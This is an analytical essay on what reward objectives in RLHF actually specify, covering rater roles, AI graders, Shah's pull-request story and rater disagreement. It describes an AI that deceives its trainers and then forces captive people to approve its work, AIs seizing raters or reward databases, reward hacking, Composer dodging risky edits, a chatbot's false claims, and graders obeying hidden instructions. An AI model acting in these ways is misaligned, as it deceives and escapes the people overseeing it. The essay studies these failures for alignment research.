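| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the work | How to pool verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare with the designers' own answers, or with other raters | Usually one verdict per case, with dissent treated as noise |
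| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant expertise | Is this true, given what you know? | Compare with other raters | Usually one verdict per case |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Do not expect agreement | Record the share of raters on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to produce this? | Do not expect agreement | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as the usual default |

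Coyne argues that extension can't be combined with authority, because developers who select raters for agreement and overrule them when they disagree remove the independence that authority requires. Extension usually conflicts with evidence too, because a rater can't track both what the designers consider harmful and what really is harmful unless the two coincide. The exception is when the designers want raters to find out the truth or the community's view, in which case the project should be run as an evidence project. Evidence and authority fit together best. For example, people accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to be right and partly because the jurors were picked at random.

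Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension and Anthropic's project as evidence, but he finds small inconsistencies in both. OpenAI asked candidate raters which groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about, which makes more sense if raters know things the designers do not. Anthropic said it aimed "not to define or prescribe what 'helpful' and 'harmless' mean", but Coyne says its researchers discussed hard cases with raters in a Slack channel. This criticism may be unfair, since Anthropic mentions only pay and reporting problems when describing the channel.

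His complaint about vague instructions is more serious. OpenAI told raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A rater could apply company policy, their own idea of harm or their community's. If raters interpret the instruction differently, the reward model learns from a mixture of ratings based on different standards.

The roles also imply different objectives. Under extension, the objective is the designers' judgement, and the instructions are an incomplete record of it that the designers can correct in a chat room. Under evidence, the objective is the fact or the community's opinion, and the instructions only set the question. Under authority, the objective is whatever the raters decide, and the instructions are more like a ballot paper. Coyne recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities, such as extension for tone and authority for political controversies,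 which would give one model several objectives. He concedes that somebody would still have to decide how much each should count.

The text itself is not the objective in any of these roles. The closest case is a 2022 DeepMind project in which raters judged whether an answer broke specific rules, such as a ban on offering financial advice. Coyne counts this case as evidence about an objective matter. The rules are the objective there only if each rule determines which answers break it, regardless of what the raters or designers think.

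### Cases the text does not settle

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) gives an example in which the instructions do not settle which answer is better. A user feels tired and has trouble concentrating. The instructions ask for answers that are accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety. One answer sends the user to a doctor at once and mentions a brain tumour, while another says that they are surely healthy and need more sleep. Two raters can accept all three principles but choose different answers because they rank the principles differently, and their recorded choices will not show that reason.

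Buyl and colleagues sort comparisons between answers into consensus (the relevant principles all favour one answer), conflict (they favour different answers) and indifference (no principle decides). Behrooz Razeghi's *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) stresses their finding that a large part of the safety data they examined falls under conflict or indifference. Raters also sometimes went against a consensus, which Razeghi attributes to misreading or ignoring the text. A specification can exist even if people apply it badly, so this doesn't rule out the text as the objective. Indifference doesn't rule it out either, because a rule may score two answers equally. Conflict is a stronger objection, because the same text supports scoring an answer both above and below its rival.

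Designers can add rules for conflicts, as OpenAI did in its final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues told raters that being truthful and harmless usually mattered more than being helpful, but that they should prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or lending. This is more careful than a bare list of virtues, but raters still have to decide what counts as "much" and "slightly". The raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) were trained and followed a structured procedure, yet they kept meeting pairs of answers that they could not settle with confidence.

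Philosophers have a more radical version of this problem. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that any course of action can be made to agree with a rule under some interpretation. In an example from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein, someone who has only ever added numbers below 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic asks how they know that they didn't mean "quus" by "plus", where quus is a function that matches addition for numbers below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Their past sums fit both functions. Stating a rule for adding, such as counting two heaps together, doesn't answer the sceptic, who will ask what they meant by "counting".

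Rating instructions contain a finite number of words and examples, so the sceptic can ask the same question about "harmless". Similarly, every CoinRun training level fitted both "get the coin" and "go right".

The natural reply is that people who learn a rule together do apply it in the same way, and that training can make them more consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends breaking "high quality" into parts such as accuracy and completeness, and giving examples of each. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) has a simplified rule of this kind for rating refusals from 1 to 7. A short apology with a statement that the model can't help scores 7, each fault such as a judgemental tone lowers the score by a point, and any disallowed content reduces it to 1. Two careful raters using this rule would seldom differ by much.

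This reply seems good enough against the sceptic. The sceptic's argument would apply equally to the plus sign in a line of reward code, and nobody doubts that CoinRun had an objective. But everyone agrees on which machine runs the code and can look at its output, whereas rating instructions have no agreed machine. In easy cases, the shared habits of careful readers settle what the instructions require, but in hard cases careful readers disagree, and someone has to decide which reading is right.

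Each ruling by an adjudicator then adds something that the written instructions lack. After a few months, the researchers' replies in a shared chat room might matter more than the document. The objective would have to include those rulings and the ones the researchers would give on cases that have not yet come up. Rulings on these future cases are also counterfactual verdicts, but by the designers rather than the raters.

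### Instructions that change during a project

Designers also rewrite the instructions themselves. Ouyang and colleagues report that their instructions "evolved over the course of the project" as they found confusing or inconsistent passages and better understood what they wanted to measure. Early on, they asked raters whether an output was potentially harmful. They replaced that question because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the output, and asked more specific ones, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class.

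The rating instructions differed most between training and testing. When collecting training ratings, the team told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations it reversed the order, "since this is what we really care about". Suppose a user asks for something dangerous, and one answer explains it well while the other declines. Raters following the training instructions should prefer the explanation, but under the evaluation instructions they should usually prefer the refusal.

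Someone who thinks the rating instructions are the objective can explain this reversal. On their view, the training instructions were the objective, the evaluation instructions were closer to what the designers wanted, and the gap between them was a failure of outer alignment that the designers knew about and accepted. This is probably the clearest case in which calling the instructions the objective explains something.

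Gradual changes to the instructions are harder to handle. If the team fits one reward model to verdicts from several versions, dating each version does not help, because no single version describes what the model was fitted to. Sorting the verdicts by version and using only those from one version would solve this, but the team would have to throw away data it has paid for.

### AI graders and written principles

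The rating instructions are more plausibly the objective if an AI model applies them instead of human raters. A team can freeze the model, give it the same instructions each time and run it on any answer, which makes the instructions look much more like code.

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, introduced a well-known version of this. Human raters still judged helpfulness, but for harmlessness a model compared pairs of answers using a "constitution", a written list of principles. Developers now also use model specifications, longer documents about how a model should behave, and rubrics written for a single task.

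As Buyl and colleagues point out, the grader in Constitutional AI is given one randomly chosen principle at a time. When two principles favour different answers, its verdict depends on which one was chosen. Over many comparisons the preferences average out, but each principle's weight then depends on how often it is chosen. If every item is equally likely, a list that mentions privacy in three separate items gives it three times the weight of something mentioned once, which the people who wrote the list may not have intended.

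Several recent experiments tested whether different graders apply the same text in the same way. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gave three leading models of the time OpenAI's full published Model Spec and asked them whether answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of graders agreed on between 68% and 77% of answers. Two graders flagging answers at random, at Claude's and o3's rates, would agree about half the time.

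In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false. Claude flagged it because it left out well-established theories despite the Model Spec's emphasis on factual accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than mistakes. No grader was consistently the strictest. Claude flagged the most answers overall, but it passed an explanation of loan decisions that o3 flagged for lacking a disclaimer.

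The researchers wrote their scenarios to force a choice between two values, so these figures describe hard cases. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used real conversations between users and a chatbot in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and had five smaller open models judge whether answers complied. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. Fairly little disagreement can produce this result, because one dissenter in five is enough. If each model independently departed from the standard reading 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of all cases.

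He and colleagues then tried two remedies borrowed from law. Telling every grader to use the same method of interpretation, such as reading rules narrowly, generally reduced disagreement, though some methods did little for some rules. Rewriting the rules worked better, and almost eliminated disagreement between twelve ways of reading the five rules they tried it on.

One of the rewrites made a rule less demanding, although most of the seven people who reviewed the change saw no substantial shift in meaning. The original rule required every answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning it. An answer that doesn't mention torture, such as a soup recipe, arguably breaks the original rule but clearly satisfies the new one. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency does not guarantee a match with what the rule's writer intended.

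The most favourable result comes from *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026). Using a detailed constitution for each category of content and a panel of models reduced disagreement between models by a factor of up to 57 on real conversations. The models also followed the text more closely than human raters, who tended to fall back on intuition. Most of the remaining disagreements arose where more than one provision applied and the constitution did not specify what to assume about the user's intent. Sorting conversations into categories is probably easier than judging which of two answers is better, but the finding suggests that much of the disagreement elsewhere comes from instructions that lack detail.

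### The text or the grader

Replacing the grader while keeping the rating instructions is a simple way to find out how much each contributes to the objective. If the verdicts stay the same, the grader only applies the instructions, but if they change, part of the objective was in the grader.

Some changes are harmless, since the zero point of a score is arbitrary. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), seven AI graders gave the same submissions quite different scores but often ranked them in the same order. A less harmless difference was that models scored their own submissions about 9 percentage points higher than other graders did. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap on final submissions was 37 points.

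Small changes in how a team describes the grader can also affect the marks, so the marking scheme may not be the whole specification. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), one model marked computer science exam answers with the same grading prompt but different descriptions of the marker. Its marks averaged 3.57 points too high when it was called "lenient" and 6.93 points too low when it was called "exacting". It refused to grade when it was called "strict".

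*Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (2026) reviews a larger body of work and finds that a rubric written for the specific task improves AI graders' agreement with human graders more than anything else. It also reports that AI graders are inconsistent between runs, favour long answers and sometimes follow instructions hidden in the answer they are grading. A policy trained against such a grader can learn to exploit these flaws, as it can with a reward model.

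One could say the text and the frozen grader together are the objective. In form, that combination meets the tests about as well as a reward model does, and it has the same weakness. For example, if a grader favours long answers under a rubric that never mentions length, developers try to fix the grader.

Developers do not always defer to the text, though. Zhang and colleagues found that OpenAI's models all refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The refusals break the rules on a literal reading, but it is far from clear that OpenAI would respond by changing the models rather than the document.

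The rating instructions are most plausibly the objective where competent graders agree on what they require and the designers accept the result. If the instructions are detailed and the task is narrow, this can include nearly every case. In other cases, someone has to decide what the instructions should mean. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* proposes that people stop judging individual conversations and instead write the constitutions and resolve the cases on which graders disagree. People would then decide far fewer cases, but they would still decide the hardest ones.

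## Are the raters' verdicts the objective, and which verdicts?

If people still decide the hardest cases, perhaps their decisions are the objective. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah wrote two versions of a story that show why it is hard to tell which decisions would count.

In the short version, developers train an AI system to write pull requests from conversations in which people explain what they need. Programmers check each pull request and merge it (add it to the project's code) if it is useful, and the AI gets a reward for each merge. During training, the programmers always judge correctly. After deployment, the AI builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that only add useless print statements.

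The longer version adds that the AI had noticed it was in training and wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful. It was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers whether each version was a case of outer or inner misalignment. Most called the short version outer, and almost all called the longer version inner. These answers conflict, because the longer version is the same story with more information. If the longer version is clearly a case of inner misalignment, the short version must be either inner or ambiguous.

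Someone could defend both answers by saying the first was a guess that most ways of filling in the short version involve no deception. One researcher said afterwards that this was roughly their reasoning. Shah doubts that many others thought this way. He suspects that a story sounds like outer misalignment when it describes the training process and like inner misalignment when it describes the model's thoughts, whatever the facts are.

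The quiz was small and informal, and the researchers changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so it is weak evidence of what they believe on reflection. But people who replied to Shah after reading his explanation still disagreed. One called both versions inner misalignment, another saw outer and inner failures in both, and a third blamed a badly defined reward.

### Two objectives that fit every verdict

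Shah's own explanation is that nobody has established what the objective was. It might have been how useful a pull request is, as judged by a programmer. It might also have been how likely a programmer is to merge it. Every verdict in training fits both:

| Event | Is the code useful? | Does a programmer merge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Good pull request in training | Yes | Yes |
| Bad pull request in training | No | No |
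| Print statements on a human farm | No | Yes |

If the objective was usefulness, the AI failed to pursue it, which is inner misalignment. If the objective was merging, the AI found a very effective way to achieve a bad objective, which is outer misalignment. The extra information in the longer version doesn't settle which objective it was, because that information is only about the AI, and even a complete recording of training wouldn't settle it.

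CoinRun's coin and wall posed the same problem, but the researchers could run the reward code on new levels, whereas the developers in Shah's example have no such code.

It is similarly hard to tell what the model learned. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that if a model can tell when it is being evaluated, a finite set of behavioural tests can't separate two hypotheses about it that agree on every tested case and differ elsewhere. Inner alignment therefore compares what the model learned with what it was supposed to learn, and the training record doesn't settle either, though researchers can at least investigate the first by running the model on new inputs.

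A commercial system now resembles the one in Shah's story. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the responses of real users. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing fell until the team noticed and changed the reward.

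Diagnosing that fault doesn't require a counterfactual verdict, because Composer asked the questions during training and the reward function favoured them. Shah's farms are harder to classify because no farm existed during training. If his AI kept learning after deployment, as Composer does, the farm's merges would produce real rewards, and "likely to be merged" would be a much better description of what the developers were training it to do.

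### From recorded verdicts to counterfactual ones

The pull-request story is an instance of a general argument, which has four premises:

1. An objective must score behaviour that nobody has rated.
2. If the objective consists of raters' verdicts, only counterfactual verdicts can score that behaviour.
3. A counterfactual verdict depends on the circumstances in which we imagine the rater giving it.
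4. Nothing in the feedback process determines which circumstances to imagine.

"The raters' verdicts" therefore refers to a single objective only once somebody chooses the circumstances in which the raters give them. Shah accepts that we can then easily sort failures into outer and inner.

The first premise is the coverage test again. Someone could reject it and look only at the verdicts that raters gave, without imagining a hypothetical case like the programmers on a farm. Shah also considers this approach, under which a failure is outer if the feedback in training was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the model generalised badly.

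To decide whether the feedback on a training task was good, we may still need to know what reward other answers to the same task would have received, such as a pull request that leaves out a requested feature to avoid a security hole. We also need to define good feedback. If it means rewarding useful code, both versions of the story are inner misalignment. If it means rewarding useful code written for the right reasons, the programmers in the longer version gave bad feedback, because they rewarded an AI that was deceiving them. The longer version, which almost everyone called inner misalignment, is then outer misalignment.

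The second premise is hard to deny, because raters record only a finite number of verdicts, and how a reward model extends them to new cases depends partly on its random seed.

There is good evidence for the third premise, some of it about pull requests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four open-source maintainers to review pull requests without telling them who or what had written each one. These included 47 pull requests that people had written and the projects had already merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those 47.

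METR treats the maintainers' rejection of 32% of the human-written changes as noise and adjusts its scores for AI systems to account for it. The maintainers also worked under unusual conditions, with old issues and without the automated checks they normally use. They rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections probably concerned finishing touches. The rejections still count against treating "would be merged" as a fixed property of a piece of code, because the decision depends on which maintainer we ask, when, and with what tools.

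What the rater knows can matter even more. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people shop in a simulated online store with a chatbot's help. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the chatbot. Shoppers rated the service out of 5 after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again. The average rating fell from 3.74 to 2.65 for a chatbot trained on immediate ratings, but hardly changed, from 3.69 to 3.71, for one trained on ratings given after a simulated outcome. The ratings used to train both chatbots came from a language model rather than from people.

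Here the same person actually gave two verdicts on the same conversation. Most of us would prefer the informed verdict, but that preference comes from our view of what ratings are for. An ordinary feedback process would record the immediate rating.

The fourth premise is the easiest to attack, because the process might seem to determine the circumstances. We can imagine the rater in the conditions that held during training, at a desk with the code on the screen and free to refuse. This works for most unrated pull requests, but less well for the farm, because taking away the programmers' freedom is part of the behaviour we want to score. We could sensibly use a free programmer's judgement of a description of the farm instead of the captives' clicks, but that would be our choice, because the training process never included that task.

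### Asking the raters

One reply to Shah was that we often do know what reward we would have given, because we can ask. If someone showed the programmers a description of the farm, they would say they didn't want it.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes a method that trains a generative model of an environment, uses it to produce examples of behaviour that has not happened, and has a user judge them. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to an agent that collected objects in a three-dimensional world, with human contractors supplying all the data. The agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by standard reinforcement learning.

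In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) describe imagined outcomes by a few features, without using a simulator, and ask which of two outcomes is better. For example, a question about pandemic policy might compare few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown with more cases under looser rules. In one version of the method, they keep every set of feature weights that fits the answers so far, and next ask about a pair of outcomes that those sets rank differently.

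We can apply the method to Shah's story. Let a pull request's score be

w₁ × useful + w₂ × merged

where "useful" and "merged" are each 1 or 0. In training, a good pull request scored w₁ + w₂ and a bad one scored 0, so the verdicts establish only that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 0. Useless code that captives merge scores w₂, and useful code that nobody merges scores w₁. The training verdicts don't determine which is larger. A programmer who answers that one question has ruled out half of the possibilities.

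Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that their method performs at least as well as methods that collect real behaviour. But the answers in their experiment came from a known reward function or a language model, so it doesn't test how reliably people judge imagined outcomes.

Asking is probably the best practical response, but it doesn't refute the argument. It gives us the verdict a programmer reaches when calmly reading a description, and we could have chosen other circumstances. It also works only for possibilities that somebody has thought of. The formula above has a term for merging because Shah's story made us think of it. If a description leaves out whether the programmers are free, we can't learn how much their freedom matters by asking more questions about usefulness. The list of verdicts also stays finite, however many answers we add.

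### Verdicts that never affected the model

Another objection in the same reply to Shah was that a verdict nobody gave had no effect on the trained model, so it seems strange to use it to explain why the model failed. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to distrust the classification.

The objection shows that two of the five tests conflict. Recorded verdicts drive training but cover very little behaviour, while the verdicts raters would have given in other cases cover all behaviour but can't affect training, because nobody gave them.

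The objection seems right about repairing a model. If the programmers would have misjudged only situations that never arose in training, correcting their judgement about those situations would produce the same model. Developers would have to include those situations in training.

As a general rule, though, the objection would also stop us from saying that the CoinRun agent missed its objective, since the rewards on the new levels never affected that agent. We can say so because the code that produced the training rewards would have produced those rewards too. A defender of the raters' verdicts can make a similar claim about people. A programmer's way of judging code caused the verdicts in training, and it would have caused verdicts on other code. On this view, the objective is the programmer's disposition to judge, which covers code the programmer never sees, just as a glass can be fragile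 even if nobody drops it.

I think the claim that the verdicts are the objective is strongest when "verdicts" means the raters' dispositions to judge, because a disposition can both drive training and cover unrated cases. But dispositions depend on conditions. A glass is fragile if it breaks when dropped on a hard floor, even though it may survive a fall onto a mattress. Similarly, a programmer is disposed to merge useful code under some conditions and any code under threat.

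### Approval or the thing approved of

The researchers who have tried to choose the conditions disagree. When a reader asked Hubinger whether it would be an outer alignment failure if a model used a security hole in the training software to hack its reward, he said it would, because the ways a loss can be hacked are part of what it specifies. He would also count every channel through which a model can affect anything as part of its output. By this standard, the farms are part of the AI's output, the captives' merges count in full, and the objective was terrible.

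Hubinger's rule has the advantage that nobody has to imagine an ideal rater, because the score is whatever number the training process would have produced. But under this rule, almost any objective becomes bad if the model is capable enough. If a CoinRun agent could reach the computer's memory, overwriting its score would satisfy the objective better than collecting the coin. The rule also means dropping the fifth test, because capturing the raters would count as doing well.

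The researcher David Dalrymple (davidad) describes two ways to read Shah's story. The scoring function could be the average result of people's thinking when they evaluate pull requests under normal circumstances, or it could be the physical process in which people respond to the AI's actions and click "merge". Dalrymple leans towards the physical process, and regards the function as ill-defined in both versions. He thinks separating the choice of an objective from success at achieving it is useful mainly when the objective is a program. He wants a formal function that scores the whole policy, which also requires a formal model of the world.

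Defining the verdicts by normal circumstances is closer to how people usually talk. We call a shirt blue if it looks blue in daylight, even when it is under a green lamp. But daylight is easier to recognise than normal code review. METR's maintainers reviewed old changes without their usual checks, while the original reviewers could discuss a change with its author and ask for revisions. The original conditions are more normal, but when a model is trained on thousands of quick verdicts, the raters work in conditions more like METR's.

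*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) suggests another way to choose which verdicts count, taken from Kripke's answer to his sceptic. On that answer, a use of "plus" is correct if it survives a community's practice of correcting mistakes. Programmers have such a practice, since they reverse bad merges and argue about them, but captives cannot take part in it. The paper points out that a benchmark lacks this correction because it is a frozen record of judgements on fixed cases. A file of recorded verdicts lacks it too, so on this proposal the objective is the programmers' continuing practice, which the training data only samples.

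Designers can also stipulate the circumstances. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) gives the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago. The agent cannot change what the envelope contains. The paper generalises this by having designers choose a policy and define the objective as the reward function that the learning process would have arrived at if the agent had followed that policy. For Shah's AI, the policy might be to write code and do nothing else. The farms then earn no credit, because the objective depends on what the programmers would have concluded if the AI had never built any. This satisfies the fifth test by construction. It also makes the designers' choice explicit, since a different policy could lead the programmers to different conclusions.

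In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes looking at what the verdicts are about rather than at the verdicts themselves. He separates the reward process from the specified goal. The reward process includes observing and evaluating the model's behaviour, assigning rewards, and updating the model. The specified goal is what this process rewards, or would reward in situations that did not occur, provided that nobody tampers with the process.

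Carlsmith's simplest example is an AI rewarded for collecting gold coins. The coins are the specified goal, and the mechanism that counts them is part of the reward process. An AI that learned to want gold in general would do well in training if coins were the only gold there, but it would collect gold cupcakes instead where those were easier to get. Similarly, if developers had a nearly perfect form of RLHF that rewarded a model for being helpful, harmless and honest, those qualities would be the specified goal, and the raters would only be measuring them.

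Commenting on a draft, Hubinger said he cared most about the case of human approval. Carlsmith replied that he was wary of treating approval as the specified goal, because the thing people approve of seemed a more natural candidate. He has good reason to distinguish the two. If the reward itself is always the goal, nobody could solve outer alignment even in principle, since a model could always do better by seizing the reward. On Carlsmith's account, the goal in Shah's story is useful code and the farms are tampering, so the failure is one of inner alignment.

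Yet Carlsmith doubts that any single specified goal would survive much scrutiny, because the goal depends on where we think the reward process begins. If it begins when the software registers a click, it rewards clicks, however the AI obtains them. If it begins when a programmer starts reading, it rewards code that looks useful to that programmer in the time available. It rewards useful code only if we include the programmer's judgement in the process and assume that judgement is accurate.

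Carlsmith's account gives the attractive answer for nearly perfect raters, but for ordinary raters it may make approval the objective again. In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues found that, for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, shoppers' immediate satisfaction had no significant correlation with how well the purchase served them. In one example, such a chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. Nobody had tampered with the ratings by seizing a button or changing a database. If the specified goal is whatever an untampered process rewards, here it looks more like making pleasing claims than giving good advice.

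### Different ways to want a reward

Even if the objective is the raters' approval, it is unclear what counts as approval. Carlsmith distinguishes several things that a reward-seeking model might care about, and each is a possible meaning of "the raters' approval".

He contrasts actual with conditional reward. If raters check one answer in twenty, a model that seeks actual reward has a reason to get its best answers checked. A model that seeks conditional reward has no such reason, because its objective is only the rating each answer would get if somebody checked it.

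The reward process a model tries to satisfy can also be fixed or changeable. In 2024, a model trained in 2023 might still try to do what the 2023 process would have rewarded. Or it might try to satisfy whatever process is current, which would give it a reason to predict changes and perhaps to bring them about. Carlsmith thinks a fixed target would be safer, but that it is less likely because further training would penalise a model for following an outdated standard.

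Carlsmith's last contrast is between concrete and platonic processes. A concrete process is physical, such as particular contractors pressing particular buttons, and a model can interfere with it. A platonic process is hypothetical, such as the opinion that a panel of careful evaluators would have formed. The contrasts overlap, since the 2023 process no longer exists by 2024, which makes its verdicts hypothetical too. Carlsmith calls this "extremely messy" and hopes that experiments will soon replace the speculation.

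*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue between Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, shows how much these differences could matter if a powerful AI aimed at "the process that produced the ratings". If the AI took that process to be a hypothetical person judging snapshots of the world, it would arrange whatever the snapshots show and neglect the rest. If it took the process to be the raters themselves, it might lock them into suits that press the thumbs-up button for them. If it took the process to be a database entry, it would fill the database with approvals.

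Tyre objected that training would penalise plans to seize the raters, since raters who saw a simulated version would strongly disapprove. Wentworth replied that the AI could instead learn that seizing simulated raters earns a bad score from the real raters who are watching, while seizing the real raters earns a good one. The verdicts in the simulation fit both "never seize anyone" and "never do what the real raters will mark down".

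Tyre also suggested that the problem would disappear if raters knew everything. Wentworth agreed only in part. With perfect raters, good outcomes and good ratings would never differ in training, so nothing in training would favour ratings over outcomes. But the AI could still have learned to pursue either, and the two could differ after training. Shah made the same point with programmers who were perfect judges of the code they saw. Better raters make the verdicts more accurate, but that doesn't settle whether the objective is the raters' approval or the thing they approve of.

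### The policy that raters would approve of most

If we settle on one kind of approval and one set of circumstances, outer alignment at optimum then depends on what the best possible policy would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *AGI Ruin* that raters make regular and predictable errors, so the best explanation of their verdicts includes the errors. He says an AI that managed to "perfectly maximize the referent of rewards assigned by human operators" would kill them.

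This claim is about maximisation. As Wentworth points out in the dialogue, training on human ratings could still turn out well, because the trained AI might not maximise ratings at all. The claim also depends on what "ratings" means. If ratings are signals from physical raters, Yudkowsky has a direct argument, since deceiving or replacing the raters also produces a high signal. If they are what free and well-informed people would say, no AI gains anything by replacing the raters, and the argument has to rely on their errors alone.

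Wentworth thinks rating errors could be enough to make the highest-rated outcome lethal. Ratings that are slightly wrong everywhere do little harm, but ratings can be wildly wrong in unfamiliar situations, and a strong optimiser may steer towards those situations. That seems plausible, but it falls well short of showing that the highest-rated outcome would be lethal under every reading of "rated".

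Hubinger makes the more modest claim that we do not know what the optimum of approval is. He compares two ways of training a model with the help of a person who can consult the model while working. In imitative training, the model learns to produce the answer that this person would give. The ideal result is a person who can consult other people, who can consult others in turn, without end. Researchers call this imaginary tree of people HCH. Every part of it is a human being, so we can reason about how it would behave.

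In approval-based training, the model learns to produce the answer that the person would approve of most. In the scheme Hubinger describes, the person consults the model while deciding what to approve. He argues that the ideal result is therefore a tree in which people alternate with models trained to win approval, rather than the answer that HCH likes best. If clever answers can mislead people, errors can enter at every level of the tree.

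One proposed fix is to have the person write an answer first and then rate the model's answer by how close it is to their own, which would turn approval into imitation. Hubinger is sceptical because the person still reads the model's answer before rating it, and reading it may change how they compare the two.

Hubinger's confidence in imitation is open to dispute. One critic observed that human society is also made of people and often does things no sensible individual would choose, so a vast tree of people might be dangerous too. Hubinger's contrast between imitation and approval still identifies a difficulty with approval that differs from Shah's. In the pull-request story, we can't say which rule the verdicts express, whereas in Hubinger's case we may know the rule exactly and still not know what satisfies it best. Ordinary RLHF has a simpler form of the same problem, since the answer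 a rater would like most, out of every possible string of text, is almost certainly one no rater has ever seen.

All of these proposals refer to the programmer or the rater as if only one person were judging. METR had two maintainers for one of its projects and randomly assigned each code change to one of them, so each change got one verdict. When several raters judge the same output, they often disagree.

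## What do ratings specify when raters disagree?

When two raters compare the same pair of answers, they typically agree about three times in four. That figure has changed little since the first projects that trained language models on human judgments. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters choosing the better of two summaries agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6% agreement among the raters who trained InstructGPT. Those raters had passed a screening test that selected for agreement with the researchers. Agreement was slightly higher, at 77.3%, in a separate group who had not taken the test, so the screening does not seem to have made raters agree more with one another.

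An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), reports much lower agreement, but its raters picked the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25%. The researchers agreed with their hired raters on 38% of choices about sentiment and 46% of choices about summaries.

Hiring experts has not removed the disagreement. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Researchers often restate such figures as kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

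κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Raters would agree 50% of the time by chance, so agreement of 71.4% gives a kappa of about 0.43, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts agreed more on law and regulation (0.50) than on the arts (0.35).

*TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on a sample of 300 prompts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), panels of five judged the aesthetics of images and were unanimous on only 42.4% of pairs, but unanimity among five is harder to reach than agreement between two. If each rater independently picked the more popular image 84% of the time, all five would agree on about 42% of pairs, and any two would agree on about 73%, which is closer to the figure in *TaP*. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, the two experts who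 judged each pair disagreed 50.1% of the time, although their five-point scale left more room to differ.

Agreement in a published dataset can be much higher than it was among the people who rated it. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, had about 1,000 raters score answers for helpfulness. The initial weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more, was 0.465. The researchers and their contractor then clarified the guidelines, removed raters who often disagreed with others, and kept the three most similar scores out of up to five, which raised kappa to 0.706. Dropping the 10% of samples with the widest remaining disagreement raised it to 0.791. In total, they excluded about half of the ratings. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, used similar rules on a larger dataset and report 0.890 for the 40,476 pairs they kept.

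Some of this gain comes from the selection itself. If five raters choose between two answers by tossing coins, at least three will always pick the same answer. A team that keeps only the three most similar verdicts will therefore find perfect agreement, even though the verdicts reflect no preferences.

### Mistakes, tastes and readings of the task

Whether a team should filter out dissent depends on why raters disagree. Removing a dissenting verdict brings the data closer to what the raters think if the verdict was a slip, but changes the objective if it was a considered opinion.

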